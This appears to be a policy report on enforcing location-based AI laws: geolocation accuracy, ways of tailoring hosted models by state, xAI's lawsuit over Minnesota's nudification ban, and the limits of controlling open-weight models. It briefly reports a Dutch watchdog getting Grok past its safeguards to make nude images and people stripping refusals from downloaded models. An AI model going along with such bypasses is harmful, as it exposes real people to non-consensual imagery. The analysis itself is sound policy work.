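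Apple and Google offer privacy relays, which replace a user's IP address with one from the same general area so that local services can keep working. That area may be too large to show which state's law applies. Google builds regions of about a million users each and tries to follow state lines, but in thinly populated states a region may have to cross them, according to MaxMind's *Impact of consumer privacy networks on geolocation, online security, and business tactics*. Apple's users can choose to reveal only their country and time zone. A user in the Central time zone could be in Minnesota, Texas or any of more than a dozen other states.

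A VPN can give a user an internet address far from where they are. Databases can often identify the address as a VPN's, so the provider knows not to trust the location, but they can't show where the user really is. About 1.75 billion people, a third of all internet users, regularly use a VPN, according to APNIC. The figure appears in APNIC's account of GeoComply, a company that sells stricter location checks and benefits when simple lookups look inadequate. Many of these people use a VPN to work from home or to prevent snooping on public Wi-Fi, so a provider that treated every VPN user as someone evading the law would be wrong most of the time.

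Sometimes the database gives a location even when it has no good information. Iyengar and colleagues mention a farm in Kansas to which databases assigned millions of IP addresses, because the companies knew only that the addresses were in the United States and the farm was near the middle of the country. A service that relied on those entries would apply Kansas law to people all over the United States.

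### When the address belongs to a developer or an agent

All of this assumes that the user's own device contacts the AI provider, but API requests often come from an app's server instead. If a homework app with students in every state rents servers in Virginia, a lookup will correctly place the servers in Virginia but won't show where any of the students are. MaxMind warns that it can sometimes locate the server that hosts a website but not the people using the site.

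This problem is easier to detect than the errors on mobile networks. A provider knows which requests come through its API, and databases can often identify an IP address as belonging to a data center, so the provider can tell that the location is useless. But it needs help to find the right one. The app's developer could look up each student's IP address and send the state with the request, and engineers at the December workshop proposed a standard way for software to attach a rough location to a message. The provider would have to trust the developer, though. A small developer might never have looked up its users' locations, and a dishonest one could claim that they all live in the state with the loosest rules.

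Agents cause a similar problem for the services they visit. Say a man in Duluth asks a hosted agent to make some pictures. The agent runs in a data center in Oregon and uses another company's image tool, so the image company sees a visitor from Oregon. The company that runs the agent may know the man is in Duluth, because he sent the task from his phone, but it has no particular reason to tell the image company and may have promised him not to.

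A user may also change location during a long task. If the man sets the agent to work in Duluth in the morning and collects the pictures across the bridge in Superior that evening, a lookup at the start gives Minnesota and a lookup at the end gives Wisconsin. If a law depends on the user's current location, the provider would have to decide which moment counts.

### When Bluesky and Dreamwidth blocked Mississippi

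In August 2025, two small social platforms tried to block users in Mississippi. A state law requires social media services to make reasonable efforts to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, and to get a parent's permission for minors. The Supreme Court let the law take effect that month while a legal challenge continued. Bluesky, a social network similar to the old Twitter, decided it didn't have the resources to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* (2025) quotes the company's statement that age checks need "substantial infrastructure and developer time investments". On August 22, Bluesky began refusing connections from IP addresses that appeared to be in Mississippi.

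Dreamwidth, a blogging site, did the same. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the result censorship but blamed the state, because both sites had acted to avoid heavy fines.

Bluesky's block on Mississippi let some people in the state through from the start. The Mississippi Free Press interviewed six Bluesky users in the state for *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults*. One of them, Nic Nichols, found that the app worked on mobile data but not on Wi-Fi, probably because her carrier sent her traffic through a gateway in another state. The same kind of routing can shut out people who have never been to Mississippi, if their carrier's gateway is there.

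Four of the six used a VPN to get around the block. "If we all just get free VPNs, then we're all back on Bluesky", said a user named Max, who wondered what the law was for. We can't tell from six people who cared enough about Bluesky to talk to a reporter how many Mississippians did the same. Bluesky could not easily have counted them, because their VPNs made them look like visitors from elsewhere. A VPN company can count new customers in a state after an age-check law takes effect, but it doesn't necessarily know why they signed up.

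Bluesky reopened in Mississippi on December 8, 2025, for adults only. Users there now have to give their name, birthday and address to an outside age-checking service, then prove their age with a credit card, a photo of an ID, or the last four digits of their Social Security number. Bluesky said it still would not track children's activity in the detail that the law requires. It still has to work out who is in Mississippi. If the lookup wrongly places someone in Memphis, Tennessee, across the state line, that person is no longer locked out, but has to hand over personal information under another state's law to use Bluesky.

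Dreamwidth has since warned its users about similar bills in other states. New Jersey had several pending, and by Dreamwidth's count, three-quarters of them would force the site to block all connections from that state.

### A rule for Minnesota alone

Small error rates can produce large numbers of mistakes when a service has many users and the state is small. Suppose an AI company switches off an image tool for users who appear to be in Minnesota, under these assumptions:

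- **Users:** the service has 100 million, all in the United States.
- **Minnesota's share:** 1.7% of them, or 1.7 million people, are in the state.
- **Minnesotans correctly placed:** 90%.
- **Outsiders wrongly placed in Minnesota:** 0.2%.

On these figures, 1.53 million Minnesotans lose the tool, as the law intends, and 170,000 keep it. The company also restricts 0.2% of its 98.3 million users outside the state, or 196,600 people. In total, it restricts about 1.73 million people, about 11% of whom are not in Minnesota.

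In general, if s is the state's share of users, h the fraction of people there whom the lookup places correctly, and f the fraction of outsiders whom it wrongly places there, the share of restricted users who are outsiders is

f(1 − s) ÷ [hs + f(1 − s)]

The 0.2% is roughly what a lookup with 90% accuracy would produce. If the lookup misplaces a tenth of all users and scatters them evenly among the states, each state gets about a fiftieth of that 10%, or 0.2% of all users. Real mistakes aren't scattered evenly, and more of them would involve people in Fargo than people in Miami.

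The 90% figure is also higher than MaxMind's estimate for American states, which is 80%. At 80%, with the errors spread in the same way, f rises to 0.4%. The company then misses 340,000 Minnesotans and restricts about 393,000 outsiders, who make up 22% of everyone it restricts. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because some of the failures in the 80% figure may be addresses with no state in the database, and not all of those users would be assigned to another state.

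When a rule covers a smaller state, a larger share of the people it restricts are outside that state. Wyoming has about a tenth of Minnesota's population. With the original error rates, a rule for Wyoming alone would restrict 153,000 people who were in the state and nearly 200,000 who weren't.

The company could let users it restricts correct a mistake by sharing their phone's location. In the Minnesota example, this would help the 196,600 people outside the state who were wrongly restricted, if they are willing to share their exact location to make a picture. It would not help find the 170,000 Minnesotans the lookup missed, because they still have the tool and no reason to report the error. To find them, the company would have to require precise locations from the 98 million users it does not restrict, more than 99.8% of whom are outside Minnesota.

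## How a hosted model is made to behave differently by place

Once a service has guessed that a user is in Minnesota, it has to act on the guess. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google Maps already does this with disputed borders, which it draws differently depending on where the user is. Google can prepare each version of a map in advance because the number of disputed borders is limited. A chatbot or an image tool makes something new for every request, so nobody can check the local versions beforehand, and the provider has to change the process that produces them.

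A service can adjust a hosted model's behavior to the user's location at several points between the request and the reply. It attaches the guessed location to the request as a short code, such as US-MN, which any later step can read. The table lists the methods from coarse to fine.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost of one more jurisdiction | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a feature off | The location code | An error message or a missing button | A line in a settings file | Lawful uses disappear too |
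| Routing to another model | The code and the request | An answer from a model with different limits | Little, if a suitable model exists | Worse answers to harmless requests |
| Local instructions | The request and a paragraph on the local rule | An answer shaped by the paragraph | Writing and testing the paragraph | The model misapplies it, or a user gets around it |
| A filter that reads a policy | The written policy and the request or draft answer | A verdict to allow or block | A policy and a set of test cases | Some violations pass and some lawful output doesn't |
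| A separately trained version | Many examples of locally suitable answers | A new file of parameters | Training, testing and hosting, repeated for each new model | The version goes out of date when the law changes |

### Switches and substitutes

A switch is the most dependable of these methods because it doesn't require judging the request, but it is also the least precise. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, xAI told the court that people use Grok Imagine, its image tool, for coloring pages and restoring family photographs. If xAI turned the whole tool off in a state that had banned only fake nudes, people there would lose those uses too.

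A provider can disable only part of a tool, such as edits to uploaded photos, and leave the rest on. Its engineers then have to find every way users can reach that feature. The same image editor may be available in an app, inside a chat window and through an API, and disabling photo edits in the app doesn't disable them in the other two.

Routing sends the request to a different model. Anthropic already does this with blocked requests to Fable 5, and making the routing depend on the user's location as well would be a small change. But if a provider routed every request from a state to a more limited model, a law about images would also leave students there with worse help on their chemistry homework. The provider can avoid this by diverting only the risky requests, but then it needs a filter to identify them. It also has to check that the substitute obeys the local rule, because an older,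 weaker model isn't necessarily more cautious.

### Local instructions, and what models know of local law

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a provider places before the user's first message. To follow New York's 2026 law, a provider could add a paragraph for users in New York who may be minors, telling the model not to flatter them or suggest that it has feelings. Writing the paragraph takes an afternoon, and testing it takes longer. The paragraph slightly increases the computing cost of every request that includes it.

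Models usually follow such instructions, but a long conversation or a persistent user can weaken their effect. A model can also apply them too broadly. For example, an instruction not to flatter users might make a chatbot cold to a 14-year-old who has just passed an exam.

A provider could tell a model to follow the law where the user is, instead of writing separate rules for every state and country, but this would work only if the model knew the law of each place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge in *Place Matters*. They took 100 questions about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, removed details that tied them to one place, and asked each question as if it came from Los Angeles, London or Sydney. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in late 2024. Each model had to cite a law, down to the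 subsection, and summarize it. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then looked up the citations and graded 900 summaries.

| Place | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Only 0.5% of the models' citations were to laws that didn't exist. Usually they named a real law but cited a nonexistent subsection or misdescribed what the law said, which is harder to notice.

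These percentages overstate the risk for a provider today. A citation one subsection off counted as a minor error, and the lawyers didn't grade the practical answer that came with each citation. The models tested are also two years old, and a current model that can look up a statute would probably do much better. The difference in accuracy between places may last longer. When the models cited Australia's national employment law, 39% of the summaries contained an error. When they cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, all 32 did. Curran and colleagues suspect that models do worse on smaller jurisdictions because less has been written about their laws, but they couldn't check the training data. If they are right, models will be least accurate on the laws of the states and small countries that a provider is also most likely to overlook.

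New laws are an even clearer problem. A model trained before May 2026 can't have learned the final text of Minnesota's ban, so a provider is much safer putting the rule itself into the instructions than relying on the model to recall it.

Janowicz and colleagues suggest something similar for questions of fact. Their example is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is sold freely in some countries, sold only on prescription in others, and banned in some. Sports authorities have also restricted it. When the researchers asked several AI systems about it in June 2025, most gave an answer correct only for the United States. A few used the user's location or listed some national differences, but none mentioned the sports restrictions.

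A model wouldn't need to know a user's location if it listed every place's rule. For pseudoephedrine that would take pages, because US states also differ on how much a shop may sell at once. States also keep changing their rules. Oregon and Mississippi, for example, stopped requiring a prescription in 2022. Janowicz and colleagues would rather the system looked up the relevant facts in a database that records where and when each one holds. Listing every rule doesn't help with a ban, because an image tool would still break Minnesota law if it showed a user there a picture that Minnesota bans and Wisconsin allows.

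### Filters that read a written policy

A conventional filter is a classifier that engineers train on thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content. They have to collect new examples and retrain it for each new rule, as Anthropic did over roughly two weeks in June. A policy-reading filter is a language model that receives a written policy along with the content and checks whether the content breaks it. To cover another state, the provider gives the same filter a different document. Lawyers can correct the document without any retraining, so this approach takes the least work when there are many detailed rules.

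A provider can run the filter on the request, on the draft answer or on both. Checking the request is quicker and avoids producing an answer that the service will discard. But a harmless-looking request can lead to a forbidden picture, so the provider often needs to check the result too. Chatbots normally display a text answer while they are still writing it, so the provider has to either delay the answer until the filter has checked it or risk cutting it off in the middle.

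A filter's errors matter more when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose Minnesotans ask for 100,000 image edits in a day and 500 of them are illegal. A filter that catches 98% of illegal edits and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones would block 490 illegal edits and 995 lawful ones. Ten illegal edits would get through, and about two-thirds of the blocked edits would be lawful.

Those figures assume that the filter runs on every Minnesotan's request. If the location lookup identifies only nine in ten Minnesotans, and illegal requests are spread evenly across the state's users, 50 of the 500 illegal edits never go through the filter. The filter misses another nine of the remaining 450, for a total of 59. A perfect filter would still leave 50, so the provider would stop more illegal edits by improving its location data, or by running the same filter on everyone, than by improving the filter.

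A provider can reduce the filter's own errors by running it several times. Curran and colleagues asked each legal question ten times and kept the most common reply. The more replies matched, the lower the error rate (rank correlation −0.89). A provider could likewise send a case to a stricter check when the filter's verdicts disagree. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, so a company would probably reserve them for doubtful cases. Repeated runs also don't help when the policy itself is unclear, because the filter may give the same wrong verdict every time.

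### Separately trained national versions

A provider can also train a separate version of the model for a country or state. Engineers collect example questions with answers that suit the place and train a copy of the general model on them, a process called fine-tuning. This produces a second file of parameters, or a small add-on file that modifies the original. Fine-tuning can change behavior that is hard to describe in written instructions, such as how directly a chatbot discusses religion, and a user can't remove the change just by asking the model to ignore its instructions.

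Training separate versions of a model is a recurring expense. If a provider made one for each of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, and released four new models a year, it would have to train and test 48 versions annually. Each would need testing for safety as well as for compliance with local law, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals that the developer trained into the original. When a legislature amended its law, the provider would have to retrain that version or patch it with instructions. For a state law, a filter achieves the same result more cheaply. A national version makes more sense for a large country with its own language and many rules about what a chatbot may discuss.

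The provider would also have to decide whose views the version should reflect. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, and Janowicz and colleagues point out that these ratings vary with language and culture. A panel from Paris might rate an answer about secularism differently from a panel in Marseille. Broad corrections can also affect answers that nobody meant to change. Janowicz and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black and female Nazi soldiers after Google tried to make its images more diverse.

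OpenAI has used a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The rules are too long to include with every request, so the model learns them in training. Janowicz and colleagues propose a geographic version. Someone would first have to write down the rules for each place and period, in more detail than a choice between answering and refusing. The model would also have to learn when location matters, as it does for a question about pseudoephedrine but not for one about the speed of light. The researchers haven't built such a system. It would let one model serve every place, but the model would need retraining whenever a rule changed, unless it looked the rules up.

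### Defining success

Janowicz and colleagues also offer a formal definition of what all these methods are trying to achieve, which they call geo-alignment. Let q be a user's query, o an output, and g the geographic context, meaning a place and a time. S(o | q, g) is the probability that the system gives output o to that query in that context. L(o | q, g) is the corresponding probability under an ideal distribution of locally appropriate outputs. D measures how far apart two distributions are, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. A system is geo-aligned if, for every query q and every context g,

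D(L(· | q, g), S(· | q, g)) < ε

The definition allows for more than one good answer, because L can spread its probability over several. In the researchers' invented example, someone in the United States asks whether they can buy pseudoephedrine over the counter:

| Answer | Ideal, L | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with an ID | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| It requires a prescription | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
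| Be careful about doping rules | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the ideal | 0 | 0.771 | 0.029 |

They measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard formula that multiplies each ideal probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the system's probability and adds up the results:

D(L, S) = Σ L(o) ln [L(o) ÷ S(o)]

System 1 scores badly because it almost never mentions prescriptions or doping. System 2 mentions them somewhat too often but is much closer to the ideal.

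This measure works well for helpful answers but poorly for bans. If a law forbids an output, L gives it a probability of zero, so the formula multiplies that output's term by zero. A system that matches the ideal except for producing a forbidden picture once in every hundred requests would produce 10,000 illegal pictures over a million requests. Its distance would still be −ln(0.99), or about 0.010, which is a better score than System 2's.

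Reversing L and S in the formula has the opposite effect. The distance becomes infinite if the system has any chance at all of producing a forbidden output, and no real filter could pass. For a ban, it is simpler to measure the forbidden outputs directly. With P again as the set of outputs that a place permits, the provider wants

S(P | q, g) ≥ 1 − ε

which means that at least a share 1 − ε of the outputs are lawful. Janowicz and colleagues present the Kullback-Leibler formula only as a simplified example, so their definition can accommodate a different measure. They also warn that averaging a system's score over many queries will hide rare failures, and rare failures are what a law with penalties per violation punishes.

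Someone still has to work out L, which the researchers say is hard because regions can have vague boundaries or little data, some queries are complex or rare, and the acceptable tolerance varies from case to case. State law has the advantage of exact boundaries, whereas nobody can say exactly where one attitude to privacy gives way to another. But the rule itself can still be inexact, as xAI found when it had to apply Minnesota's.

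### X's promise in January

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok users made sexualized pictures of real people. The Minnesota legislature received an estimate of 3 million such pictures in the first 11 days after a one-click editing tool appeared on X, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children. The news aggregator Particle News gives a range of 1.8 to 3 million, based on several independent analyses.

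In mid-January, X promised geoblocking along with limits on editing. To geoblock, the company had to look up users' locations, keep a list of places where such images are illegal, understand what each law forbids, and update the list when a legislature changed the law.

The safeguards soon failed when a Dutch watchdog got Grok to produce nude images shortly before a court hearing in Amsterdam. The judge found the January measures unproven and banned Grok from making such images without consent, with a six-figure daily fine for violations, Particle News reports. The demonstration shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often, or whether the service misjudged the location or the picture.

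Minnesota had no ban on these tools in January. When its law took effect on August 1, the state belonged on X's list.

### What Minnesota's law forbids

The law, House File 1606, applies to companies that let people access, download or use a tool that can "nudify" a picture. Nudifying means altering or generating an image or video to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that an original image didn't show. The result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part belongs to that person. An older Minnesota statute defines "intimate part" to cover the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, as quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*.

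A filter can't apply this definition by looking only at the finished picture. The state's lawyers explain that a picture of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo is lawful because he has chosen to be photographed that way. But if someone uploads a photo of a fully dressed man and has Grok put him in a Speedo, the ban applies. The two pictures could look identical, so the filter has to compare the output with the uploaded photo. If the user typed only a famous person's name, there is no upload to compare, and a cautious company would block any picture that showed the swimsuit.

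The law also covers pictures of people who agreed to them. The state's lawyers argue that this restricts people little, because a consenting adult can pose for a real nude photo. It also makes the law easier to apply with a filter, which cannot verify consent. The law exempts pictures that a person makes with substantial skill, for example in Photoshop.

The boundary around satire is the hardest part to write into a policy, and a company can't write a precise one for its filter when the state's own lawyers are unsure of the rule. xAI told the court that the ban could cover shirtless men and a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The state replied that parody is exempt because a reasonable person wouldn't take it for real. Yet its brief also calls a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman "perfectly acceptable" if made without automatic tools, which suggests that the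 same picture from Grok might be illegal. The state's lawyers even proposed that, without clear guidance in state law, the federal court should ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means.

xAI also objects that the law imposes strict liability, which means that a company can break it without knowing or intending that a user made an illegal picture. A company that bans nudification in its terms of service, and enforces the ban, gets no exemption. The state's answer is that xAI clearly knows how to find illegal uses. Gizmodo reports that xAI claimed to have suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. These numbers do show that xAI can detect many violations. They say nothing about how many it misses, and under strict liability the missed ones count. Besides the state's penalties, victims can sue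 for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

### Grok's Minnesota version

xAI complied by tailoring Grok. By the time of the September ruling, it said it had disabled the nudification capability for users in Minnesota and added restrictions to Grok Imagine there, Ticong reports. It also reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10%.

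The restrictions show that a large provider can give one state its own version of an AI product within weeks. This is useful evidence because companies often describe such changes as impractical. But the change was relatively easy for Grok, because image editing is a separate feature and xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, so the company had filters and staff to enforce this before Minnesota acted.

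The 10% figure is difficult to interpret. If xAI had been blocking 20 of every 1,000 edits, a 10% increase would bring that to 22, while an increase of ten percentage points would bring it to 120. The figure also doesn't separate illegal edits from lawful ones that the filter blocked by mistake. And xAI had a reason to emphasize the increase, since it was trying to persuade a judge that it was losing users because of the law.

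The restrictions have not been tested from outside the company. Someone could send the same set of edit requests from phones in Duluth and in Superior, just across the Wisconsin line, and count the pictures returned in each city. That would test both the filter and the location lookup, which may place one in five American users in the wrong state. Without such a test, xAI's account establishes that it put the restrictions in place, but not that they kept Minnesotans from making the pictures.

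### The lawsuit

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims: that the law restricts speech because of its content, and that it is overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the unlawful. If a law restricts speech for its content, the state normally has to show that it used the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. xAI argues that existing laws against spreading fake nudes are a less restrictive alternative.

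The state's lawyers say the ban regulates a tool, as a law might regulate lock picks, and that any speech belongs to Grok's users. They say xAI can't speak for those users in court because it forbids them to make these pictures and has sued at least one of them. They also argue that much of the ban is plainly valid because the Constitution doesn't protect child sexual abuse material or obscenity. That last argument is strong against a request to strike down the whole law. Their claim that the ban has nothing to do with content is weaker, because nobody can tell whether the ban applies without looking at what the picture shows.

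xAI's statement that it could disable the feature selectively became part of the state's case. The state's lawyers drew two conclusions from it. Any financial harm to xAI must be small, because the company could adjust its product. And the law must be narrow, because complying with it meant blocking one capability and leaving the rest of Grok alone. A provider in xAI's position faces an awkward choice. If it tailors its product, it avoids penalties but makes the law look bearable, and if it doesn't, it risks the penalties while it waits for a ruling.

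The early rulings depended mostly on timing. In an *Order* (Frank, 2026) on July 31, federal district judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law before it took effect the next day. He thought xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that "harm is not immediate". In August the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

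On September 4 Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. To decide on one, a court considers whether the challenger will probably win, whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with harm to others, and what the public interest requires. Frank based his decision on the last three. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him as writing that the balance of harms and the public interest tip "steeply in favor of the State". He didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would examine them fully later. The state's pending motion to dismiss raises those issues directly.

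xAI appealed the same day. It also asked Frank to suspend the law during the appeal, and he refused that too, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on September 9. The company then took the request to the federal appeals court in St. Louis, the Eighth Circuit, where it disputed that it had delayed and said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News.

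Bot Mutiny reports that the Eighth Circuit granted the request on October 2 in a single sentence, without giving reasons. The judges may have thought xAI would probably win on free speech, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay and the harm. Their order lasts while the appeal continues. News reports describe the law as on hold, but xAI's original motion asked the court only to bar enforcement against xAI, so another company with an image tool in Minnesota would need to check the order's wording before relying on it.

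## Open-weight models running on the user's own machine

xAI could give Minnesota its own version of Grok because every picture came from xAI's servers. Once a Minnesotan has downloaded an open-weight image model to a gaming PC, its developer can no longer check her location or filter her requests.

The developer can't see what happens either. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which covers its Llama models, explains that once someone has downloaded a model, Meta has no access to the inputs or outputs unless the user sends or publishes them. Meta couldn't count a copy's conversations in Minnesota, let alone tell whether any broke the law. A hosted service keeps records that can help the police, and companies such as xAI send reports to the clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, but a model running at home sends no reports.

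New rules don't change how already downloaded copies of a model behave. If Simon Willison's script had used a downloaded model instead of Fable 5, it could still be working. Someone who wants an output that a new law forbids has no reason to install a stricter version of the model.

Some people who remove a model's trained-in refusals also share the result. The Chinese company MiniMax explains the terms of its video model H3 in *Q&A About License*. One commenter there wrote that they had made an uncensored version of another company's video model, and asked whether they could do the same with H3 and offer it on a website, with filters to keep it legal.

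### Refusals that travel with the weights

Restrictions that a developer trains into a model for one country stay in the model when people in other countries download it. The best-documented case is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 in Mandarin on 646 politically sensitive topics, using the company's API. The API sometimes returned no answer, only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The message probably comes from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, in which case a downloaded copy wouldn't produce it.

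Other restrictions are in the model's parameters. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (2025) found that on some political questions about China, R1 skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock positive statement about the country or a plain refusal, even when people ran it locally. The paper calls R1 the first locally run model to show such censorship, which earlier reports had mainly found in web chatbots. A local copy runs without a DeepSeek filter, so the refusals must come from training.

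DeepSeek probably trained R1 this way to satisfy Chinese regulators, though the experiments can't establish its motive. A researcher who runs R1 on her university's computers in Duluth gets the same refusals, although no American law requires them. If a developer trained a model to satisfy Minnesota, people in Wisconsin and Mumbai would also get Minnesota's restrictions, while a Minnesotan determined to make the forbidden pictures could remove those restrictions. R1 is nearly two years old, and newer Chinese models may refuse more or less often, but any behavior in a model's parameters will be copied with the model.

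### How good local models are

Memory mostly determines which models fit on a home computer. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, and users can compress it to about half a byte with some loss of quality. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model for laptops, on August 10, 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models. A compressed copy therefore takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed the same way, would take up 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has.

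Several analyses estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, and later at open-weight models of any size. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used one index that combines several tests.

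| Estimate | Open-weight models measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Any size | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Any size | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Any size | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |

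The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The smallest figure in the table, 3.4 months, is also easy to misread. It is the time between a closed model first reaching 51 on the index and GLM-5.2 doing the same. When GLM-5.2 reached 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60.

The largest open-weight models are now good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But a company with its own servers can run much larger models than a person with a laptop.

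Only Epoch AI's estimate from August 2025 is about home computers. If the same lag still holds, a good gaming PC in December 2026 can run a model that matches the best hosted models of December 2025 to June 2026. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. Even so, a PC could run a chatbot about as capable as those legislators had in mind when they wrote the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025. The estimates are for language models, so they don't show how well a home computer can edit photographs, but neither a companion chatbot nor a fake nude requires the most capable model.

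Nobody knows how many people run models at home. Download counts are a poor guide because one person may download a model several times, automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and a single copy can serve a whole office. Local users are probably a small minority of all AI users, since hosted chatbots are free to try and need no special hardware. Muse Glimmer and similar models could change that by running on an ordinary laptop.

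### Licenses that exclude a territory

Some developers try to use licenses to limit who may use a downloaded model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images and text, from individuals "domiciled in" the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there.

The restriction applies to people who live in the EU, even when they travel outside it, but not to visitors. Meta explains that EU residents may use the models at work for a company based elsewhere, but not for personal projects. A company outside the EU may also sell Europeans products built on the models, so the exclusion does not keep the models' outputs out of Europe.

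The Chinese technology company Tencent (2025) released its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model under a license that doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. MiniMax's license for H3 excludes those places and the United States. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a user named Shinku asked how that could work when Hugging Face, which distributes the file, is in the United States.

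MiniMax sells access to H3 through its API everywhere, including the places where it withholds the weights. It says its main concern is "the ability to control compliance after open weights leave our infrastructure". On its own servers, it can apply filters and follow local rules. It says it excluded the United States because of a copyright lawsuit with Hollywood studios, and the other places because their rules on AI video are unsettled. People in the excluded places can apply for a license if they promise adequate safeguards, but one commenter pointed out that the form requires a company name, which a hobbyist doesn't have.

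Meta and Tencent have both dropped territorial exclusions from some newer models. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Tencent's language model Hy3 use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't exclude any territory. Users in the EU thanked Tencent for "removing the EU license blocks". The older terms still apply to Llama 4 and Hunyuan Image 3.0, so European developers have to check each model's license.

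A license can exclude a single US state as well as a whole continent. MidnightBSD, a small volunteer-run operating system, excluded California and Brazil in response to laws that require operating systems to ask for users' ages. It's FOSS's *MidnightBSD Bans Users in Brazil and California, Warns More Regions Could Follow* quotes the new license, which bars residents of Brazil starting March 17, 2026, and residents of California starting January 1, 2027. The project also promises to add Colorado, Illinois and New York if they pass similar laws. It's FOSS doubts that the project can enforce the ban, especially against technically skilled users.

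One of MiniMax's commenters made the same objection about H3, writing that "nothing actually stops users in the sanctioned countries from downloading it". The commenter expected only companies to comply, to avoid legal risk. That is probably right, because a company has lawyers and has assets to lose, while no one is likely to pursue a hobbyist. Normally only the developer can sue over its license, and it gains little by suing people who like its model. So a territorial license mostly deters businesses, which a regulator could find anyway.

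The developer may mainly hope to protect itself by arguing that it never offered the model in the excluded state. How well this works depends on the law. Minnesota's nudification ban does not exempt companies whose terms prohibit nudification, so a clause barring Minnesotans from downloading the software might not help much either.

### Duties on developers and hosting sites

A state could instead put legal duties on the developer, but many of the duties in chatbot laws don't fit a file of parameters. The file can't give minors California's three-hour reminders, for example, because it has no clock and can't display a message. The program that runs the model could track the time and display the reminders, but someone other than the developer often makes that program. llama.cpp is a free, open-source program that runs many companies' models. If a state required it to show reminders, a user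 could delete them from the code.

Rules on outputs fit a developer better, since it can train a model to refuse certain requests. But everyone downloads the same file. If the developer published a separate version for Minnesota, Minnesotans could still download the standard one. Withholding the weights from everybody would comply with Minnesota's law but deprive people everywhere else of the model. If a state asked only for a prohibition in the documentation, as the EU's code of practice does for open-source models, a developer could comply by adding a sentence. If the developer is in China, a US state may have no practical way to enforce any duty.

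Hosting sites are more promising because their servers can look up a visitor's location before a download starts. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, recorded that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the model's Hugging Face pages carried a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". The site could block downloads from a single state in the same way, though location lookups are less accurate at the state level.

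An occasional error also matters more for a download than for a hosted service. A hosted service can check the user's location at every request, whereas a person only has to get a model once. Let h be the chance that a site correctly places a Minnesotan's connection in Minnesota, and suppose she tries n connections whose errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one download gets through is

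1 − hⁿ

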